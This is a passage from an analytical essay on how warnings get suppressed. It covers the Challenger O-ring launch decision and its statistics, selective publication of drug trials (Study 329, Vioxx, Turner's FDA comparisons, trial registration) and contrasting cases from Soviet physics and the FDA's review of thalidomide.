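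Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) quotes Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who thought the call resembled an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said that no one in their right mind would knowingly take more risk to save a few hours. Hardy was probably sincere, but his remark doesn't show what evidence would have convinced him that the risk was higher. The testimony of Lund, who changed his vote, is stronger evidence about whether the burden had shifted than Russell's general impression.

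### What the flight record showed

NASA had inspected the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Seven of those flights had erosion, blow-by or heat damage in a field joint, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. A chart of these seven alone shows no obvious pattern, since damage appears at both ends of the range. The managers' comparison that night also left out the flights without damage.

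Including the undamaged flights makes a large difference. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those twenty were lost at sea, so the second figure should be three of nineteen. The Commission's flight-by-flight table allows two checks on this result. One also counts damage to the nozzle joints. The other includes only flights whose field joints were leak-checked at the highest pressure, in case the pressure rather than the cold explains the pattern.

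| Joint temperature | Field-joint damage | Field- or nozzle-joint damage | Field-joint damage, 200 psi leak check only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66–81°F | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 23 would include all four of the coldest is 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250. Among flights with the high-pressure leak check, the chance is about 1 in 90, so the check does not explain the pattern. Including nozzle damage raises the chance to about 1 in 9, so an engineer who put every kind of ring damage on one chart would have seen a much weaker trend. These odds also somewhat overstate the evidence for a temperature effect, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data.

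The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley avoided a dividing line in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the probability of damage as temperature changes. If p is the probability of damage to any one of the six primary field-joint rings, and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted equation is

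log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

This gives each ring about a 5% chance of damage at 70°F and a 26% chance at 53°F. At 31°F the chance is 82%, or about five damaged rings out of six. Most damaged rings still sealed, so the statisticians also estimated how often damage would cause both rings in a joint to fail. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, and at least a 2% chance if NASA had waited for 60°F.

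The estimate for 31°F extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and the statisticians made it knowing what had happened. Even so, it strongly supports waiting. Under the rule for delay given earlier, reducing the risk from 13% to 2% justifies waiting unless the delay would do more than about a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. But 13% is far below "more likely than not", so a manager who wanted proof that the joint would probably fail could have accepted the whole analysis and still launched.

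Managers also estimated the shuttle's overall risk as very low. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management at 1 in 100,000. Management's figure implies about one loss in 300 years of daily launches. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might get the failure rate for mature rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

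The shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed, the chance was almost 100%. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. This made it weak evidence for the lower estimate, and the damaged rings were evidence against it.

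### Tufte and the missing chart

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation in *Visual Explanations* (1997). Thiokol had sent NASA 13 charts, and none showed damage against temperature for all flights. By concentrating on blow-by in two launches, at 53°F and 75°F, the engineers invited the objection that warm flights had trouble too. Tufte drew a single scatterplot in which an index of damage rose as temperature fell, and argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it. The claim spread widely. Tog repeats it in *From Tog on Software Design*, asserting that the slide would have saved the astronauts.

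Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the earlier launches, although they had tried to get them. Robison and colleagues also object to Tufte's index, which combines erosion, heating and blow-by into one score. The engineers' main fear was that a cold ring would not seal at all, so they cared most about how much gas had passed it. At 53°F the soot was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints. At 75°F it was light grey and covered arcs of 30 to 40 degrees, so the warm flight was not a counter-example on that measure. Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte's temperature axis mixes O-ring temperatures with air temperatures.

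Boisjoly was defending his own conduct here, and the paper makes at least one factual error, attributing the 0.171-inch erosion to the October 1985 flight when it came from the one in April. But its account of the engineers' concerns fits their testimony. Tufte is right that flights without damage were essential evidence, and the Commission also faulted both organizations for never analysing the full record. His claim about the effect of a chart is much weaker, because he assumes that managers who had rejected a warning from their own contractor's engineers would have accepted a trend line extrapolated to temperatures far below the coldest data point. NASA's managers had access to the same flight history and could have asked for that analysis themselves.

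### Vaughan's explanation and its rivals

Many accounts treat the launch as a case of knowing wrongdoing. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) cites Boisjoly's testimony as showing that top management at NASA and Thiokol knew of the O-ring problems and launched against the engineers' advice. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, more cautiously summarises the Commission as finding that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Thiokol did have a commercial motive. Nine days before his famous memo, Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor, and the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

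Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of archival research. She had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure, but came to believe they had followed them. In her account, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters repeatedly found damage, analysed it, declared it an acceptable risk and flew again. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one. Schedules and budgets shaped what everyone regarded as normal, so nobody had to choose consciously between money and lives. Information was also lost as it passed between units, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". On the night before the launch, Boisjoly could not quantify what he had observed, and in NASA's technical culture people were expected to support their arguments with numbers.

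The record from before 1986 supports much of this. The engineers who opposed the launch had helped to justify earlier flights. Boisjoly's main chart that evening came from the August briefing, which had advised that flying was safe. In December 1985 McDonald had asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol had not fixed it. Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission that he did so "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy, who is often blamed for the launch, had ordered a full review of the erosion history after the cold flight.

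Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is harder to accept. Waivers were a legitimate procedure, as she says, but NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, and the Commission found that it had not. Her theory explains the years of drift better than it explains the final hours. By then the managers had an explicit recommendation not to launch from the people who knew the joint best, and Thiokol reversed it in half an hour without any new test.

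The case for deliberate wrongdoing has a gap too, because the most senior NASA officials did not know of the objection. Thiokol's managers mostly overruled the objection rather than suppressing it. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide, although the customer's displeasure was a poor reason for them to change their minds. At Marshall, Mulloy and Reinartz did not pass the warning up because they classed it as a matter for their own level, a reason unrelated to its quality. That meets the definition of suppression, even if both men sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe.

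### What happened to the engineers

Two weeks after the accident, NASA officials told a closed session of the Commission about the teleconference without making clear that Thiokol had opposed the launch. McDonald stood up at the back of the room and said that it had. Boisjoly gave the commissioners his memos. Thiokol then took McDonald off his job and moved Boisjoly off the redesign work.

Rogers publicly condemned the company's treatment of the two men, and members of Congress introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. Thiokol, which depended heavily on NASA, reinstated McDonald, promoted him to vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Shuttles flew again in September 1988. McDonald's reinstatement depended on national attention and on a customer that Congress could influence, which few employees who raise a concern can count on.

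Boisjoly's career did not recover. Colleagues shunned him, and he left Thiokol on sick leave in the summer of 1986 with post-traumatic stress. He sued the company unsuccessfully. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics. Ebeling, who had raised the alarm that afternoon but had not confronted the managers during the call, blamed himself. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said on television ten years later that he should have done more.

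## Drug trials, where unfavourable results went unpublished

Doctors choosing a medicine were worse placed than NASA and Thiokol, which held the shuttle's whole flight record but analysed only part of it. For decades, doctors could not see the whole record. A drug company could publish the trials that went well and withhold the rest, and a doctor who read the journals had no way of knowing that other trials existed. The result is publication bias. Favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, so averaging the published trials makes a drug look better than it is.

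### What the sponsor controls

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to a drug or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy pill). The company that pays for the trial, its sponsor, usually writes the protocol, the plan that sets the dose, the comparison and the outcomes to measure. All the hospitals send their results to the company's database. A doctor at one hospital sees only their own patients, and does not know who received the drug until the company reveals it. The company's statisticians analyse the data, and a firm the company hires may draft the paper. The company also has a large say in whether anyone submits the paper to a journal. Professors who sign it may have seen only summary tables.

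Someone has to do each of these jobs, and none is improper in itself. The problem arises when a sponsor can make these choices after seeing the results. If a drug does nothing, the usual statistical test will still show a benefit on a given outcome about 2.5% of the time. With eight independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false benefit is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%, and with 28 it is 51%. The true figures are lower because a patient who improves on one scale tends to improve on others, but they are still well above 2.5%.

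The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a nearly complete record of the trials, because it receives protocols in advance and requires a company seeking approval for a drug to submit the results of all its relevant trials, favourable or not. But few doctors read the FDA's files.

### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997 SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), enrolled 275 depressed adolescents in a trial called Study 329. For eight weeks they took paroxetine (the company's antidepressant, sold as Paxil or Seroxat), the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. The protocol specified two primary outcomes for judging whether the drug had worked: the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, and the share of patients whose score halved or dropped to 8 or less. Under the protocol, a difference of four points counted as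 large enough to matter to patients.

In Study 329, paroxetine failed on both outcomes. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second trial, Study 377, patients on placebo did better than those on the drug. An internal company document from 1998 set out a plan to publish the positive data from Study 329. It included advice that admitting the company had not shown the drug to work would be "commercially unacceptable". When the document became public in 2004, a GSK spokeswoman said that it drew an inappropriate conclusion and did not fit the facts.

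The paper, published in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* with the psychiatrist Martin Keller as first author, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft from a summary of the company's report, with limited input from the named authors. The company then sent the paper to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for uses the FDA had not approved. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) notes that the authors have denied the paper was ghostwritten.

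In *Restoring Study 329*, independent researchers Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the original data according to the trial's protocol and found no significant benefit on any outcome the protocol specified. The 2001 paper had reported significant results on four outcomes, none of which appeared in any version of the protocol. According to the company's report, staff had included these outcomes in an analysis plan written about two months before they learned which treatment each patient had received. If so, the results could not have guided the choice of outcomes. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it.

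The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the paroxetine group. Some of these events had been hard to see because the company had coded them under milder terms. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* gives "mood lability" as an example and explains that the researchers could reclassify events because they had the original case forms for about a third of the patients.

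Two of the seven reanalysts had worked for people suing drug companies, including GSK, and disclosed this. The team also had GSK approve its analysis plan in advance and made its data available to others. GSK replied that the 2001 paper reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. Little disagreement remains, though, about whether the drug works in this age group. GSK itself reported in a warning to Canadian doctors that three placebo-controlled trials in depressed children and adolescents had failed to show that it worked better than placebo.

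The same warning reports that 20 of 378 young patients on paroxetine (5.3%) had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or harmed themselves, compared with 8 of 285 on placebo (2.8%). That is about one extra case for every 40 patients treated. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, so even three trials together could not establish whether paroxetine raised the risk. The FDA then pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants in young people, found rates of about 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo, and in October 2004 ordered its strongest warning for the whole class. A harm this uncommon can be detected only by combining many trials, so a company that withholds even a small, inconclusive trial hides part of the evidence.

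New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. The company settled within months for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US criminal and civil charges, and pleaded guilty to promoting paroxetine for patients under 18. The civil allegations included helping to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The settlement also covered several other drugs, so the $3 billion was not for Study 329 alone.

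The journal acted much later than the prosecutors. It first attached an "expression of concern" on 30 September 2025, about three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and its publisher to force a retraction. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal was still reviewing the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

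### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Older painkillers of the same family can cause bleeding stomach ulcers, and Merck had designed Vioxx to avoid this. To show that it did, the company ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Claire Bombardier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 that Vioxx had cut serious stomach problems by more than half compared with naproxen.

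Heart attacks, however, were more common with Vioxx. The paper reported them in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx (17 people) and 0.1% of those on naproxen (4 people). It presented this as a possible benefit of naproxen, which thins the blood slightly, rather than a possible danger of Vioxx. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three in four heart attacks. Aspirin, the established drug for preventing them, had prevented fewer than half in large trials. Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, had written in an internal email in March 2000 that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there".

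Patients on Vioxx actually had 20 heart attacks. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern about three that the paper had omitted, which at least two of the authors had known about more than four months before the paper came out. Adding them raises the ratio only from about 4 to 5. They did more to undermine the paper's claim that the excess was confined to patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts, because none of the three patients belonged to that group.

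Merck and the authors answered that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The editors replied that nobody had told them about that date, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. A trial that counts benefits for longer than harms will make the drug look better than it is, whatever the reason for the difference.

Merck did report the extra heart attacks to the FDA before the paper appeared, and the agency posted the figures online in February 2001. Three cardiologists, Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, used those figures to publish a warning in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) that August. But most doctors relied on the original paper. The FDA added the heart data to Vioxx's label in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for another two and a half years.

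A later trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. The trial's safety board advised stopping early, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

How many people Vioxx harmed is still in dispute. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham had told the Senate the previous November that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, while his superiors described ordinary scientific review. Estimates of this kind multiply the number of people who took the drug by their normal risk of heart disease and by the extra risk from the drug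 (the relative risk minus one). The extra risk is the least certain of these. In the patient records that Graham's team studied, people on ordinary doses of Vioxx had 1.47 times the risk of those on a similar drug, but the plausible range ran from 0.99 to 2.17. A relative risk of 2.17 would mean about two and a half times as many extra cases as 1.47, and 0.99 would mean none. The placebo trial makes zero very unlikely, but a total calculated this way could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

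Merck settled most of the American lawsuits in 2007 for $4.85 billion.

### Contracts that forbade publication

Both of these disputes were over the contents of published papers. Some sponsors have used contracts to stop researchers from publishing at all.

Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid, the leading thyroid medicine, with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's maker funded the study, presumably hoping to show that its product was better. By 1990 Dong had found all four equivalent. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent, and Boots, which by then owned the product, spent several years attacking the study. JAMA had accepted the paper and scheduled it for January 1995 when Boots threatened to sue. The university's lawyers told Dong she would have to defend herself, and she withdrew the paper. A scientist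 working for Boots then published his own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion. Dong's paper appeared in 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story and the FDA had pressed the company. Her finding concerned money more than danger, and the paper put the possible saving at $356 million a year, but the same clause would have blocked a safety finding too.

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need constant transfusions. By 1996 she believed that it was losing its effect in some of them, and the hospital's research ethics board agreed that she should tell her patients. Apotex, the sponsor, ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she told them. One of her contracts gave the company control over the results for a year after the trial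 ended. She told the patients anyway, and later reported that the drug might also scar the liver. The hospital removed her as programme director in 1999, then restored her after foreign colleagues intervened. At the time, the University of Toronto was negotiating a large donation from Apotex.

A review commissioned by the hospital criticised Olivieri, but a 2001 inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers found that she had acted properly, and Ontario's medical regulator also cleared her. Other specialists rejected her reading of the data. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999, and the FDA in 2011, for patients whom other treatments had failed. She may have overestimated the danger. The company's threat was still suppression, because it rested on a contract and would have applied equally to a warning that everyone accepted.

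### Counting the missing trials

These cases came to light through lawsuits, leaks and stubborn individuals, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice was. Measuring that requires a complete list of trials to compare with the published ones. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, realised that the agency's files could serve as that list. In 2008 he and his colleagues published *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, which covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They compared the FDA's verdict on each trial with what doctors could read about it. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues did the same for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

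| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or doubtful | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Among the older drugs, the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. Published reports covered 51 of the trials, and 48 of those seemed positive, or 94%. Leaving the other trials unpublished would by itself have raised the positive share to 73%, or 37 of 51. The rest of the increase came from 11 negative trials that papers presented as positive.

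The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Researchers express the effect of an antidepressant as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of patients' scores. In the FDA's data the average effect was 0.37 in the trials that companies published, with 9,115 patients, and 0.15 in the 3,449 patients of the unpublished ones. Weighting by patients gives

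(9,115 × 0.37 + 3,449 × 0.15) / 12,564 = 0.31.

The journal articles gave an effect size of 0.41, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the full record. Leaving trials out had added 0.06, and favourable reporting within the published trials had added another 0.04. With a standard deviation of 8 points on the Hamilton scale, as in Study 329, doctors would have expected a benefit of 3.3 points when the full evidence supported 2.5. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that correcting the record lowered the effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone. Differences between drugs in the published evidence therefore partly reflected how selectively their trials had been reported. As a group, the drugs still beat placebo in the full record.

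Reporting improved for the newer drugs. Of their 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were reported openly, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, a count in the 2022 paper that differs slightly from the original. The effect size was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the inflation was 0.05, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. However, two negative trials of desvenlafaxine were published only as a combined analysis, which used a different method for patients who dropped out and had a positive result.

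The 2022 paper also lists each trial's public registration number, if it had one. Eight of the 15 negative trials were registered, and companies reported six of those openly. They reported only one of the seven unregistered trials openly and left the other six unpublished. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. But five of the seven unregistered trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and most of them probably dated from before registration was usual, so the trials' age or one sponsor's practices could explain the pattern.

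Both studies measured only whether drugs work, so they don't show whether companies also hid harms. An older case suggests how leaving harms unpublished can endanger patients. In 1980 British doctors tested lorcainide, a drug that steadies the heartbeat, in about a hundred heart attack patients. Nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The doctors put this down to chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993, though nobody seems to have meant to hide a danger. During the 1980s doctors gave related drugs to large numbers of heart patients. In 1989 CAST, a large American trial of two of these drugs, found 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo. The British doctors wrote in 1993 that their trial might have given an early warning.

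### Registration and monitoring boards

The main remedy is trial registration, in which researchers enter a study and its planned outcomes in a public register before they know the results. Outsiders can then see that the trial exists even if nobody publishes it, and can compare the outcomes in the paper with the planned ones. If Study 329 had been registered this way, any reviewer could have noticed that the four significant outcomes were not in the entry.

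The US government opened a trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies used it little at first. The editors of leading medical journals later announced that they would refuse to publish any trial that had not been registered before enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months that year. The editors had no legal power, but companies wanted their successful trials in prominent journals and could not know in advance which trials would succeed. In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which made registration compulsory for most trials of drugs and devices beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to post the results, generally within a year of completion, whether or not a journal published them.

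Registration does not protect patients while a trial is under way, so large trials also appoint a data monitoring board. This is a group of outside experts who see the results by treatment group while everyone else remains blind to them. The board can only recommend stopping the trial. Boards did so in CAST and in the placebo trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, each time because of a danger that the sponsor or the profession was very reluctant to accept. VIGOR's board saw more heart problems on Vioxx in late 1999 but let the trial continue, which was defensible while naproxen, the comparison drug, remained a possible explanation for the difference. A board's value depends on its members having nothing to gain from the result, however, and National Public Radio later reported that the chairman of VIGOR's board owned Merck shares.

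### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered in advance, 2 (8%) found one.

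Unpublished trials cannot explain much of this, because nearly all trials this large are published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers had previously been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, patients did significantly better on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. Without that declaration, almost half of these trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

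That calculation shows what researchers could have done, not that the earlier ones did it. The registered trials in these data are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 might explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this, noting that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and that the Institute had taken a larger part in designing the trials.

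Their list of trials allows two further checks. More than half of the earlier trials, but few of the later ones, measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. That shift explains little of the fall in successes, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The second check is total deaths, which are about the hardest outcome to choose selectively because any reader will ask for them. Three of the five earlier trials with total deaths as their main outcome found a benefit, and none of the four later ones did. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that part of the fall came from the treatments rather than from registration, since researchers had already tested some of the best treatments by 2000.

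Comparing trial protocols with published papers gives better evidence that researchers used to change outcomes. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues made this comparison for 102 Danish trials and found that 62% had added, dropped or altered at least one primary outcome. Most of the researchers who answered a survey denied leaving any outcome unreported, even when the protocol proved that they had. Registration very probably reduces this practice because it makes the change visible to anyone who looks, but nobody can say how much of the drop from 57% to 8% it caused.

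### Late results and few penalties

Many sponsors still miss the legal deadline. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the 2007 law have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The 29.6% figure doesn't establish that, because it includes all missing results and the agency didn't compare favourable with unfavourable ones. Some sponsors who received reminders may already have submitted results that were still in quality checks. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) covers 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and reports that the average time to posting was longer than the one-year limit.

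Companies have a better record when the regulator asks for a particular study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that when the FDA approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further, companies complete that work for nearly nine drugs in ten and publish the great majority of the results.

Enforcement of the general duty to report trial results has been light. The law allows fines of up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, according to Mondaq's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results*. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones between 2013 and April 2026. The FDA's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed no fine against any of the eight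 recipients of formal notices in mid-2026. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, reported that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

About eight of the 3,000 trials in the FDA's mailing might draw a formal notice. If a sponsor with overdue results faced the same odds, and a notice always led to a full year of fines, the expected cost of staying silent would be 8/3,000 × $5.5 million, or less than $15,000. The actual cost is lower because a sponsor that receives a notice has 30 days to correct the violation before any fine. Such a sum would be negligible to a company with a damaging result and a profitable drug.

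Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, private sponsors had posted results within three years for 69% of the trials they completed in 2021, compared with 21% for public bodies such as universities and hospitals, which usually have no drug to sell. European rules allow fines for late reporting too, but authorities rarely impose them. Many academic researchers probably just move on to the next study, particularly when the last one found nothing, but a patient whose doctor lacks the result is no better off than if it had been hidden deliberately.

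## The conditions under which warnings are buried

Lysenko's critics, Thiokol's engineers and the cardiologists who worried about Vioxx had little in common, but they met several of the same obstacles. Seven of these obstacles seem general enough to matter in other cases.

1. The person who decides gains by going ahead, and other people bear most of the harm. Soviet officials needed good news about harvests, Thiokol needed NASA's business, and Merck needed sales.
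2. The finding is uncertain enough to doubt. Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger from cold, and Merck could credit naproxen with preventing heart attacks.
3. The body that pays for the work also controls the record of it, as drug sponsors control their trial databases.
4. Warnings have only one route upward. Thiokol's objection had to pass through Mulloy and Reinartz. Drug trials were an exception, because companies had to report to the FDA whatever they told the journals.
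5. Dissent is costly. Boisjoly lost his career and Vavilov his life.
6. Outsiders cannot check the claim. Doctors could not see unpublished trials, and nobody outside NASA and Thiokol knew about the teleconference.
7. Someone has made a public promise or set a deadline. Lysenko had promised new varieties in two or three years, and the shuttle had a launch schedule. Study 329 had no comparable date to meet.

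A list drawn only from failures might describe successful organizations equally well, so three more cases help to test it. Soviet physics escaped the suppression that genetics suffered, a US regulator kept thalidomide off the American market, and NASA lost a second shuttle after a long study of how it had lost the first.

### Soviet physics and the bomb

Physicists under Stalin looked as vulnerable as geneticists. *A new answer to the Needham Question* (2011) counts some of the best among the victims of the late-1930s purges. *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015) quotes an address to Stalin from a Moscow conference in September 1937, in which nuclear physicists said that enemies had entered their institutes to spy and sabotage. After the war, Party philosophers attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning contrary to Marxist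 materialism. Officials prepared a physics conference for early 1949, a few months after the session that destroyed Soviet genetics, but then called it off.

The usual explanation is the atomic bomb. Igor Golovin, a deputy to the bomb project's scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, used to say that the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suggested purging the two theories, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design depended on both. In Golovin's story, Beria reported this to Stalin, and the conference never met. The story reached print second-hand, many years later.

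The bomb may not fully explain why physics escaped a purge. According to *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012), chemistry and astronomy had no post-war purge either, and astronomers had no bomb to offer. Astronomers at a December 1948 conference condemned the theory of an expanding universe as reactionary, but no one took over their field as Lysenko had taken over genetics. The Party cared less about cosmology than about genetics, where Lysenko was promising large harvests. Kojevnikov (1996) treats the physics dispute, like the genetics session, as a ritual of Stalinist politics, which also leaves room for causes other than the bomb.

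Both explanations fit the first condition. Stalin seemed to lose nothing by suppressing genetics, but suppressing physics might have deprived him of a weapon he badly wanted. Some scientists were useful enough to the state that they had the standing to defend others. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) describes how Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician on the bomb project, spoke up for genetics after the war.

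The Soviet state protected physicists because it needed weapons, but this protection had limits. *Cosmology* (2026) quotes a Central Committee memo of January 1956 that attacked leading physicists, three of them future Nobel laureates, and found "serious ideological errors" in a colleague's report. The need for weapons also gave the state no reason to welcome physicists' warnings about them, and the leadership later refused to let Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, publish his analysis of missile defence.

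### Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American drug company Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had joined the agency a month earlier. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

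Approval was automatic if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days. Kelsey and the two colleagues who reviewed the chemistry and the animal tests all found gaps, and any one of them could have held up the application. Merrell had sent in about thirty doctors' reports, many of which Kelsey thought were closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA called the application incomplete, and did so again when Merrell resubmitted it.

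Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in long-term users of thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen it too but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. In May she wrote to him that the burden of proof lay with the applicant and that the company had not been forthright. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Murray telephoned her superior, Ralph Smith, called her letter "somewhat libelous" and asked whether it was open to reconsideration, but Smith backed Kelsey.

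Reports of nerve damage from thalidomide made Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, wonder what the drug might do to a fetus exposed to it for months. Merrell, the company seeking approval, had studied it only in late pregnancy and offered a warning label instead of a new study. Kelsey's memo of 26 September 1961, reprinted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019), records her concern and notes that Merrell's representative, Murray, wanted an October deadline so that the pill would be on sale by Christmas. On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug. It had caused severe birth defects, affecting thousands of families, mostly in Europe (The World, 2013).

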